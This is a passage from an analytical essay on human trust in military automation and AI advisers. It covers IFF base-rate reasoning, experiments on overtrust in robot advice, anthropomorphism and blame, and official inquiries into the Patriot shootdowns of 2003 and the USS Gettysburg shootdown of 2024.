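To use the rule, a crew must estimate *p*. The meaning of a missing IFF reply depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer. In an invented example, 5% of contacts are hostile, hostile aircraft never answer, and 2% of friendly aircraft don't. The table compares this with a case where the friendly failure rate has risen to 30%, perhaps because of faulty equipment or wrong codes.

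| Out of 1,000 contacts | 2% of friends fail to answer | 30% of friends fail to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hostile aircraft | 50 | 50 |
| Silent friendly aircraft | 19 | 285 |
| All silent aircraft | 69 | 335 |
| Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile | 50/69 = 72% | 50/335 = 15% |

With a threshold of 50%, the crew should fire at a silent aircraft in the first case and hold fire in the second. But if the crew doesn't notice the change, it will still believe that a silent aircraft has a 72% chance of being hostile. By following the rule, it could then fire at 285 friendly aircraft, compared with 19 in the first case. This danger is greatest for crews operating near their own side's aircraft, as the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* was when it shot down a US Navy jet in 2024.

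The share of all contacts that stay silent has risen from about 7% to 34%. This sudden increase in apparent enemies should make the crew suspect its equipment, but a frightened crew may instead take it as a sign that a large attack has begun.

The share of hostile aircraft matters just as much. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an official review of the Patriot's record in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects in the air at 4,000 to 1. The enemy objects were ballistic missiles, which don't behave like aircraft, so the ratio is only a rough guide. At that ratio, if 2% of friends failed to answer, there would be 80 silent friends for each silent enemy, and a silent contact would have about a 1% chance of being hostile.

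A second query may not help, because a broken transponder will fail it for the same reason it failed the first. In the original example, the chance that the contact is hostile would then stay at 72%. If friendly contacts' failures to reply were independent from one query to the next, a second unanswered query would raise that chance to more than 99%.

The same reasoning applies to the radio warnings to Flight 655. US ships sent five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, and Crowe listed the lack of an answer among the problems that Rogers could not discount. But according to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, arriving ships had been briefed to expect no answer on the military frequency from Iranian aircraft or airliners. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not monitoring the international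 frequency, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* also doubts that he heard the warnings. If he was listening to neither frequency, repeating the warnings did not make his silence stronger evidence of an attack.

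## What changes when soldiers treat a machine as a teammate?

An officer on the *Vincennes* testified that he had reacted to people, not to data. A crew may react the same way to a machine that speaks, has a name and seems to hold opinions. Seeing human traits in a machine is called *anthropomorphism*. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that people find faces in the moon and armies in the clouds, and Johnson took the title of his 2023 article on military machines from that remark.

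Johnson uses a psychological theory to give three reasons why people explain a machine's behaviour in human terms. They know far more about people than about machines. They also do it more when they badly need to predict what the machine will do, and when they lack human company. A soldier alone at an outpost with a drone whose software nobody can fully explain meets all three conditions.

Human-like cues present designers with a dilemma. Suppose a loyal wingman announces, "I'm turning left to look at that contact." The pilot learns at once, and without effort, what it will do next. But the sentence also implies that the wingman knows why the contact matters, which may be false. Designers often add such cues deliberately because they help people accept a machine and cooperate with it, but the cues can backfire. George Mason University's *When robot breaks your trust your brain knows it* describes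 an experiment in which an expressive robot violated social expectations. People with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding, trusted the robot less and were less willing to follow its advice.

Johnson does not want to ban human-like design. He concedes that the evidence linking it to risky behaviour and accidents is "anecdotal".

### A robot adviser that guessed

Undeserved trust is the easiest part of the dilemma to test. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had people fly 12 simulated drone missions with a robot adviser. On each mission, a person saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the person had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and the person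 answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it could not process the pictures at all. It disagreed with people half the time, regardless of whether they were right. Nobody learned during the task which answers were correct.

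| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
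| Final answers that were correct, when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance after the robot disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with someone who was right, and people were initially right more often than not. The robot disagreed in half of the missions, so the loss of accuracy over the whole task was roughly half as large.

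Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The word fits the result, but people had no way of knowing how bad the robot was. Suppose a student who was right 72% of the time assumed that the robot was right 90% of the time and that its mistakes were unrelated to the student's own. The student would expect about four disagreements in 12 missions, with the robot right in almost four-fifths of them, so changing answers would be sensible. The actual six disagreements would not have looked very suspicious. People were wrong to assume the robot was competent. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9, though they had no evidence for the difference.

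A human-like appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than its image projected on a wall. In the second experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid, 68.9% with a talking device that had cameras instead of a face, and 65.1% when that device showed its answers as text. Conversation seems to have mattered slightly more than a human-like body. But even the text-only device had first explained the task aloud, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have trusted a plain label on a screen.

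These people gave way to the robot far more often than the West Point cadets in the aircraft test, who followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, probably partly because they had only the memory of a briefly glimpsed picture to weigh against the robot's opinion. Those who changed their answers had been less confident at the start (about 50 on a scale of 100) than those who kept them (about 66). The participants were also civilians, doing a task that the researchers say bears no resemblance to real targeting. They were more reluctant to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian than one that it was hostile, so a bad adviser might more easily talk people out of a strike than into one.

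### Three months with a robot adviser

Soldiers would normally work with a machine for much longer than 12 missions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant for three months as part of a military strategy course. The assistant gathered intelligence and checked targets in a simulated command post. It was a humanoid social robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

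Each cadet then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an invented war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. After the cadets chose, the assistant sent a written recommendation to minimise total deaths. The cadets chose again, and the assistant then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths.

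After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answers, just under half of each group. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their answers again after the second recommendation. Several in the robot group had doubts about the robot's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." On average the robot was still as persuasive as the human, but with only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. It also had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked to think again.

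Wolff found in civilian experiments that AI and human advice had similar effects on moral choices. Advice to accept some deaths to prevent more had little effect in these experiments, unlike among the cadets. If a team gives a machine's moral advice as much weight as a colleague's, whoever writes the machine's recommendations has considerable influence over the team.

### Do people make less effort beside a machine?

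*Social loafing* means making less effort on a shared task than one would make alone. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, expects it in work such as finding targets and sorting intelligence. As an illustration, Johnson cites drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. The example fits social loafing poorly, since those drivers took more risk because they felt safer, and people don't think of brakes as a teammate.

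In a better test, *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) had 42 students check images of circuit boards for defects, a factory task. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had apparently already inspected, with its findings marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the task and then missed five. The students working with it found an average of 3.3 of those five, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups used the mouse to uncover almost all of each board and said they had tried hard, so the robot's partners had apparently paid less attention to what they uncovered.

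Cymek and colleagues interpret this as possible loafing, but ordinary complacency would explain it equally well. They did not test an inspection program without describing it as a team partner. The students working alone had also had better practice before the critical stage, because they had to find 72 defects themselves while the others saw them marked in red.

In an earlier experiment, people filled gift bags alongside a robot or a person, with no measurable loss of performance. The partner's reliability may account for the difference. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that people are more likely to loaf when their partner performs well. It adds that past studies did not find loafing with moderately reliable partners, and that a poor partner can even make people work harder.

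### Attachment to bomb-disposal robots

Soldiers become fond of machines. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter interviewed 23 members of US military bomb-disposal teams about the robots they used every day. Many gave their robots names or genders. Schroeder's *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* reports that the usual first reaction when a robot blew up was anger at losing expensive equipment, though some also described a feeling of loss. Alexander repeats reports from Iraq and Afghanistan of funeral-like rituals for destroyed robots, and of teams asking for a damaged robot to be repaired with its original parts so it would stay the same robot.

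Soldiers who treat a machine as a teammate might risk their own safety to protect it, even though the army bought it to take risks in their place. Alexander cites reports that this has happened, but only rarely. Despite its title, the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports that soldiers told Carpenter their attachment did not affect their work. But soldiers may not notice such an effect or may not want to admit it.

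These robots were also remotely controlled, which complicates the idea that soldiers saw them as comrades. Alexander cites research suggesting that people respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person, but may feel that a robot they steer themselves is part of their own body. Losing one might then feel more like losing an arm than losing a friend.

Soldiers do not always become attached to their machines. A speaker in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* says of the robots in Ukraine, "we don't need to feel for them. It's a hunk of iron". A team that repairs one robot for months has more opportunity to grow fond of it than a unit that expects to lose its robots quickly.

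### Shifting the blame

Johnson predicts that people will use human-like machines as scapegoats when something goes wrong, and will feel less responsible themselves. He also suggests that people may feel more responsible when they work with a machine that behaves like a human, but he does not say when to expect each effect.

Most of the military evidence favours the first prediction, although the effect is small. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 Belgian cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack. The participants rated their responsibility for each decision from −100, "not at all responsible", to 100, "fully responsible". The average was 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it, so they still felt largely responsible when a machine advised them. Cutting the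 time for a decision from 15 seconds to 4 lowered the average from 73.3 to 70.8.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports an earlier experiment by the same group that complicates this result. Cadets worked with either an aggressive or a conservative AI adviser, and its advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. They said they felt less responsible with either adviser. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event, rose in the difficult cases. People's reported responsibility for an act may therefore differ from how closely they connect themselves with it.

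The amount of choice a machine leaves people may matter more to their sense of responsibility than whether it gives advice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, an AI system offered them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. They could also reject every action, but that could not save the drone. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People offered one action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six. An officer who can only approve or reject a single recommended target is in much the same position as the people offered one action.

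People may also use a machine to avoid blame. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided money with a stranger. Those who involved an AI gave the stranger less, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Whether an officer would do the same when deciding on a strike is unknown.

### Dehumanising the enemy

Johnson warns that soldiers who see human qualities in their machines may see fewer in their enemies. They might come to think that a robot in their own unit deserves more care than a person on the other side. He adds that power over others can make people treat them as objects, and that a force with advanced weapons may have great power over a weaker enemy.

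There is little evidence that treating a machine as a teammate makes soldiers favor their own side over the enemy. Soldiers in all-human teams also care more about their comrades than about the enemy, as Johnson acknowledges in a footnote, so the machine may not be the cause. He also acknowledges that drone crews often form bonds with the people they watch. Alexander quotes a former commander of a US drone base who said that the fighting was not 8,000 miles away but "18 inches away", the distance to the screen.

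These bonds suggest that distance need not dehumanise an enemy. They are weaker evidence about the effect of treating a machine as a teammate, because a crew can bond with the people on its screen whether or not it thinks of the drone as a comrade. Testing Johnson's prediction would require measuring how soldiers regard an enemy before and after they come to see a machine as a teammate.

### Is "teammate" the right word?

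People who favour the word "teammate" argue that it reflects how the work gets done. Johnson writes that human-machine teams need the same trust, tolerance and social connection as all-human ones. Cymek and colleagues point to loafing, but also to possible benefits of company. People often do better at simple, familiar tasks when others are present, and some research has found the same effect with a robot.

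Critics such as the Swiss defence researcher Ladetto doubt that a tool can be called a teammate. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which Johnson quotes, warned that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". Faas and colleagues likewise want interfaces to discourage people from seeing an AI as a moral agent.

Much of the benefit that supporters describe does not depend on calling the machine a teammate. A pilot can coordinate with a machine wingman that announces each turn without believing that it cares about the mission. The word "teammate" does harm when it leads the pilot to expect what only a human colleague would do. A human wingman who saw a school bus beside the target would mention it unprompted. A program may ignore anything outside its assigned task, so a pilot who expected such a warning could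 take its silence to mean that the road was clear. Researchers could measure the word's effect by giving two groups of crews the same machine and calling it a teammate for one group and a tool for the other.

### The moral strain on the human partner

*Moral injury* is the damage people suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. It typically involves guilt and shame, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder centres on fear. Scharre has suggested that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons did the killing, and other researchers conclude that armies therefore have a duty to use them.

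Alexander disagrees. He argues that operators may become "morally enmeshed" with a weapon and feel responsible for what it does even when they did not choose the target. A commander can feel this way about a crime by a Marine who acted alone. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful truck driver kills a child who darts into the road. Others may tell the driver that he is not to blame, but they would think it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. Someone who launched an autonomous drone that killed a family might feel much as the driver does.

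Alexander's only data come from crews of remotely piloted aircraft. One study he cites found no significant difference in rates of mental-health diagnoses between these crews and pilots of crewed aircraft, while others found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. These findings show that physical distance does not reliably protect people. But drone crews choose their targets and fire the weapons themselves, so the findings cannot show what happens when a machine chooses the target.

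Losing the choice could make the strain worse. Alexander cites the ethicist Jai Galliott, who suggests that operators may suffer moral injury if a system prevents them from overseeing a killing in line with their own values. *Who is controlling whom?* warns that people who supervise AI in security work could become "moral scapegoats" for its mistakes. An operator with one button and four seconds might feel little responsibility at the time but a great deal after an inquiry names the dead. Alexander also quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who writes that many troops who kill from a distance come to terms with it only long after their service, if ever. A rating of responsibility taken seconds after a simulated strike could not detect such a delayed reaction.

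## Why have air-defence crews shot down their own side's aircraft?

Official inquiries into friendly fire can show how misplaced trust combines with broken equipment and unclear orders in a real battle, which simulated strikes cannot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down another Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second.

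Each time, the people in charge thought they were dealing with a missile, which removed several reasons to hesitate. A missile has nobody on board and leaves little time to think. It also does not answer IFF queries, so silence that might worry a crew watching an aircraft seems normal.

### Patriot's two modes

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles in 2003 and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. These missiles home in on radar signals, so they directly threaten a Patriot crew, which depends on its radar.

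In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s, describes how the system determines when to fire. The crew is "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode but "on the loop" in automatic mode, where it can do little to influence an engagement except stop it.

The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

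That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because the steps for intercepting a ballistic missile were too fast and complicated for people to carry out themselves. Hawley says that the Army came home too confident in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks, but the Army then cut its crews' training and used less experienced operators.

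Crews also had reason to fear missing a real attack. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system that long without restarting it.

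### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, just after it began its descent, a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. Both crew members died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry that reconstructed the events. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF query brought no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

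Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Because the missing IFF reply had helped to produce the missile symbol, it was not separate evidence that the symbol was right.

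The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault. Ground staff had successfully tested the encrypted part, called Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use them because it did not know about the fault.

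Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery could not check because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but its importance is doubtful because a power failure would probably have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The isolation may also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain, so one late shipment may have weakened two safeguards that a planner would have counted separately.

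The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and done little work on Iraq's own weapons or on recognising false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. The Tornado was following the published heights and speeds, but the people who planned the routes home had not taken the Patriot positions into account.

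No single cause was to blame, as Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament, but the board was surer of some causes than others. It said that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, a delay would probably have done so, and a better picture would have made the right identification more likely. The IFF fault was therefore the most clearly decisive cause. But some aircraft in any large force will have faulty equipment, and the other safeguards are meant to protect them.

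### The F/A-18 and an order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired again. They had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the launchers could not fire, but left the computers in automatic mode. Hawley gives the fullest account of how this precaution led to the second accident, in April.

Radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, who oversaw several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

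The battery had launched a PAC-3 missile, which uses its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight. The seeker found no ballistic missile and instead found the Navy jet. The missile killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Hawley's account, nobody had decided to shoot at an aircraft, and the tactical director had not decided to fire at all. Standby had worked like a requirement for human approval, because no missile could launch until a person acted. But the action that released the missile was one people normally think of as preparation. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

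The Defense Science Board says instead that the system had classified a coalition aircraft as a ballistic missile. The difference affects the remedy. If Hawley is right that the computer was following a false track and the missile hit the jet by chance, a better IFF system would probably not have saved White, because nobody had queried the jet. But a working IFF system would have saved the Tornado.

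An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Patriot operators can do. The board thought there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley considers this judgment a case of hindsight bias, in which knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. He does not believe the crew knew for certain what it had hit.

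Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode and later led its study of what went wrong, so he had reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, also found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

### How a good system can be a bad guide

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in the war, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

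Even the Patriot system's mistakes about friendly aircraft were rare relative to its chances to make them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and a system that wrongly fired once per million would have been expected to shoot down two or three friendly aircraft. No battery could see every flight, so the true number of observations was lower, but the board thought it could still have been in the millions.

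A crew about to fire needs to know how often the system is wrong when it calls for a launch. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. Eleven is too few to give a reliable rate, but an operator who had watched the system correctly ignore thousands of friendly aircraft could easily have guessed that the error rate was much lower.

The two figures differ because real targets were rare, the same effect as in the earlier IFF calculation. On every shift, an operator learns from some of the millions of correct observations, but may not see a false target until the error has serious consequences.

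In the third friendly-fire incident of the war, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot believed to be an enemy missile site. Fox News reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, which then bombed a radar.

### Was the Patriot crew inattentive?

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army's researchers how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley agrees with the vigilance research that people are very poor at this kind of supervision.

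This describes the job well but does not fully explain the accidents. The people who watched Mackworth's clock missed signals. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed its signal and acted on it within about a minute, but did not question the label. That is closer to complacency, except that the crew's instructors had taught it to behave this way. A well-rested crew with the same training might well have fired too, so shorter shifts alone would probably not have prevented the accident.

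Hawley's criticism of the training supports this reading. The Army assessed crews largely on whether they completed set drills correctly, and its own inquiry later criticised these "rote drills" for leaving out critical thinking. A crew could therefore qualify by following the steps quickly, without having to decide whether the system was wrong. Hawley argues that such training makes people "brittle" in the same way as the software, because neither can cope with a case outside the expected pattern.

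He also doubts that a person at the controls means much by itself. US rules required "positive human control" over such weapons but never clearly defined it, and in his experience officials were satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

Some of the problems began during development, long before crews used the equipment. *Machine Failing* quotes Hawley recalling an early Patriot control so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it gave the equipment to soldiers anyway. The paper argues that the Pentagon usually consults a system's future users only when it is almost finished and expensive to change.

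The Defense Science Board was more troubled by the IFF system. It found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's airborne radar aircraft were far from sharing a common picture of the sky, although planners tended to assume they did, and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

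### How the *Gettysburg* lost track of friendly jets

The *Gettysburg* should have been better connected than the Patriot batteries. It was the air-defence commander for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s group of ships, which was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Navy released a heavily redacted report on the shootdown in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and other press accounts quote it at length.

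Two separate systems that helped the ship recognise friendly jets had been failing for weeks. One was Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities. The other was the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sometimes showed old data, failed to display replies in one of its modes, or did not match replies with tracks from the network that combines radar data from several ships. According to Marine Corps Times, the group had done almost nothing about the IFF failures.

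The ship's crew also had little practice working with the rest of the group. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and had returned to the Red Sea just three days before the accident. The ship took no part in planning the group's first strike on Yemen, on 21 December. The carrier's air wing prepared an air-defence briefing for that night, but the air-defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it.

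The carrier launched its strike at about 17:00 GMT. Link 16 failed about an hour later and stayed down until just after 21:00. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to voice concern.

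A new watch took over in the ship's combat information center while the jets were on their way back. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". Some people on the ship also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

Each of these mistaken beliefs made the other more dangerous. An operator who knows that the IFF is broken has no reason to treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, as the earlier calculation showed, and one who knows that friendly jets are still in the air has a reason to check. The new watch apparently thought that the IFF worked and that the jets were down, so they could easily mistake an unknown object coming towards the ships for a Houthi missile.

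The radar picture was poor as well. The *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A Navy radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. An operator who had watched the jets all the way from Yemen would have had more information to identify them than one who saw them appear close to the ships.

### "Stop shooting at us"

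At about 23:25 GMT, which was already 22 December in the Red Sea, the *Gettysburg* fired at a returning F/A-18F as it approached the carrier to land. The jet was carrying fuel for other aircraft. Its two crew members saw the missile rise and at first thought it was aimed at a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it reached the aircraft. Rescuers pulled them from the water.

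The crew of a second F/A-18, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept one hand on the ejection handle. After its motor burned out, the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) puts the distance at about 100 feet. The second crew landed safely. The *Gettysburg* also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

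Others in the group had begun to realise what was happening. At 23:25, a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the staff, gave no order to stop or hold fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

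Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so an order even two minutes after the first call would have been too late to stop the second launch. An immediate order might have stopped it. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have given one, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The rest of the delay did no further damage only because the ship did not fire at the third jet.

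The investigators concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident, citing "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly. Many of the details are redacted, but it is clear that the carrier was recovering its own aircraft, one of the jets was on its final approach, and at least one screen showed friendly markings. This information was spread among several people and ships, and the captain's team did not bring it together for him, so he had to decide whether to fire without having it.

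### The finding against the captain

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports the investigators placed most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They also blamed others up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to speak up and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

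They applied a demanding standard, judging the decision against all the information available to the captain, not only what he had understood at the time. They accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his options. But they thought he could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the watch's weak performance. By contrast, the Navy had asked whether the *Vincennes*'s captain acted reasonably on what he had been told, the approach Rochlin criticised.

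More senior officers shared some responsibility. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. Marine Corps Times reports that Hodges was relieved as captain in January 2025, while The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not said what disciplinary action it took against anyone.

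The Navy's public summary is misleading about the causes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the naval term for speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be wrong. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist goes further and reports that no mechanical failures contributed.

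That can be true only if "mechanical" excludes electronics and software. The passages quoted by The War Zone include the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the decision. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers, and that the Navy had worked to correct the software. Someone who read only the Navy's summary would think that the people on the *Gettysburg* were solely at fault.

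### Comparing the three shootdowns

The table sorts the main failures by type. Some could go in more than one row.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed target | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missile |
| Equipment | Aircraft's IFF failed; battery lacked communications equipment | Interference created a false track | IFF and Link 16 kept failing; radar coverage was reduced |
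| Display | Broad criteria produced a missile symbol | A missile that did not exist appeared as a track | Friendly jets appeared as "unknown" |
| Attention | Crew noticed the symbol but did not question it | Director forgot or did not know that batteries were in automatic mode | New watch did not know about the IFF fault |
| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Same training | Ship had little practice with its group |
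| Command | Routes home ignored Patriot positions | An order to prepare caused a launch | Some units missed the briefing; cease-fire order came too late |

Equipment failed in every case, but the failure was most dangerous when nobody knew about it. The Tornado's crew thought that its IFF was working, and so did the new watch on the *Gettysburg*. Either could have taken precautions if it had known about the failure. Without a warning light to show that equipment has failed, a crew may keep relying on it and mistake the lack of a signal for information.

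The Tornado and the *Gettysburg*'s targets were also on their way home. A friendly aircraft returning to its base or carrier descends towards the place the air-defence crew is protecting, much as an attacking missile would. Its course and descent are therefore weak evidence that it is an enemy, and commanders can expect the same pattern after every mission. The Defense Science Board, concerned about the unreliable IFF, called for safe corridors as extra protection for returning aircraft.

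The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement and its training, whereas key people on the *Gettysburg* failed to carry out the steps that should have prevented the shot. Telling crews to follow procedures more strictly might therefore have saved the Navy jet but would not have saved the Tornado.

The two cases also differ in how the crews relied on their machines. The Tornado case was a plain commission error, because the crew acted on a wrong label from the computer. The *Gettysburg*'s display failed to mark the jets as friendly, and people drew the wrong conclusion from that, but the display did not label them as missiles, at least at first. Research on whether people obey wrong advice therefore applies more directly to the Tornado case than to the *Gettysburg* case.

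This evidence does not show how much each failure raised the risk. Other crews probably worked with faulty IFF, poor training or missing information without an accident, and nobody held inquiries into those cases. To estimate the effect of a broken IFF, for example, researchers would need to know how often ships had the same fault without firing at friendly aircraft.

### Three jets over Kuwait

Friendly fire can happen without a highly automated battery or ship. In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait, reportedly to a crewed Kuwaiti fighter. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that one of the pilots was shot down again about a month later, by a surface-to-air missile over Iran.

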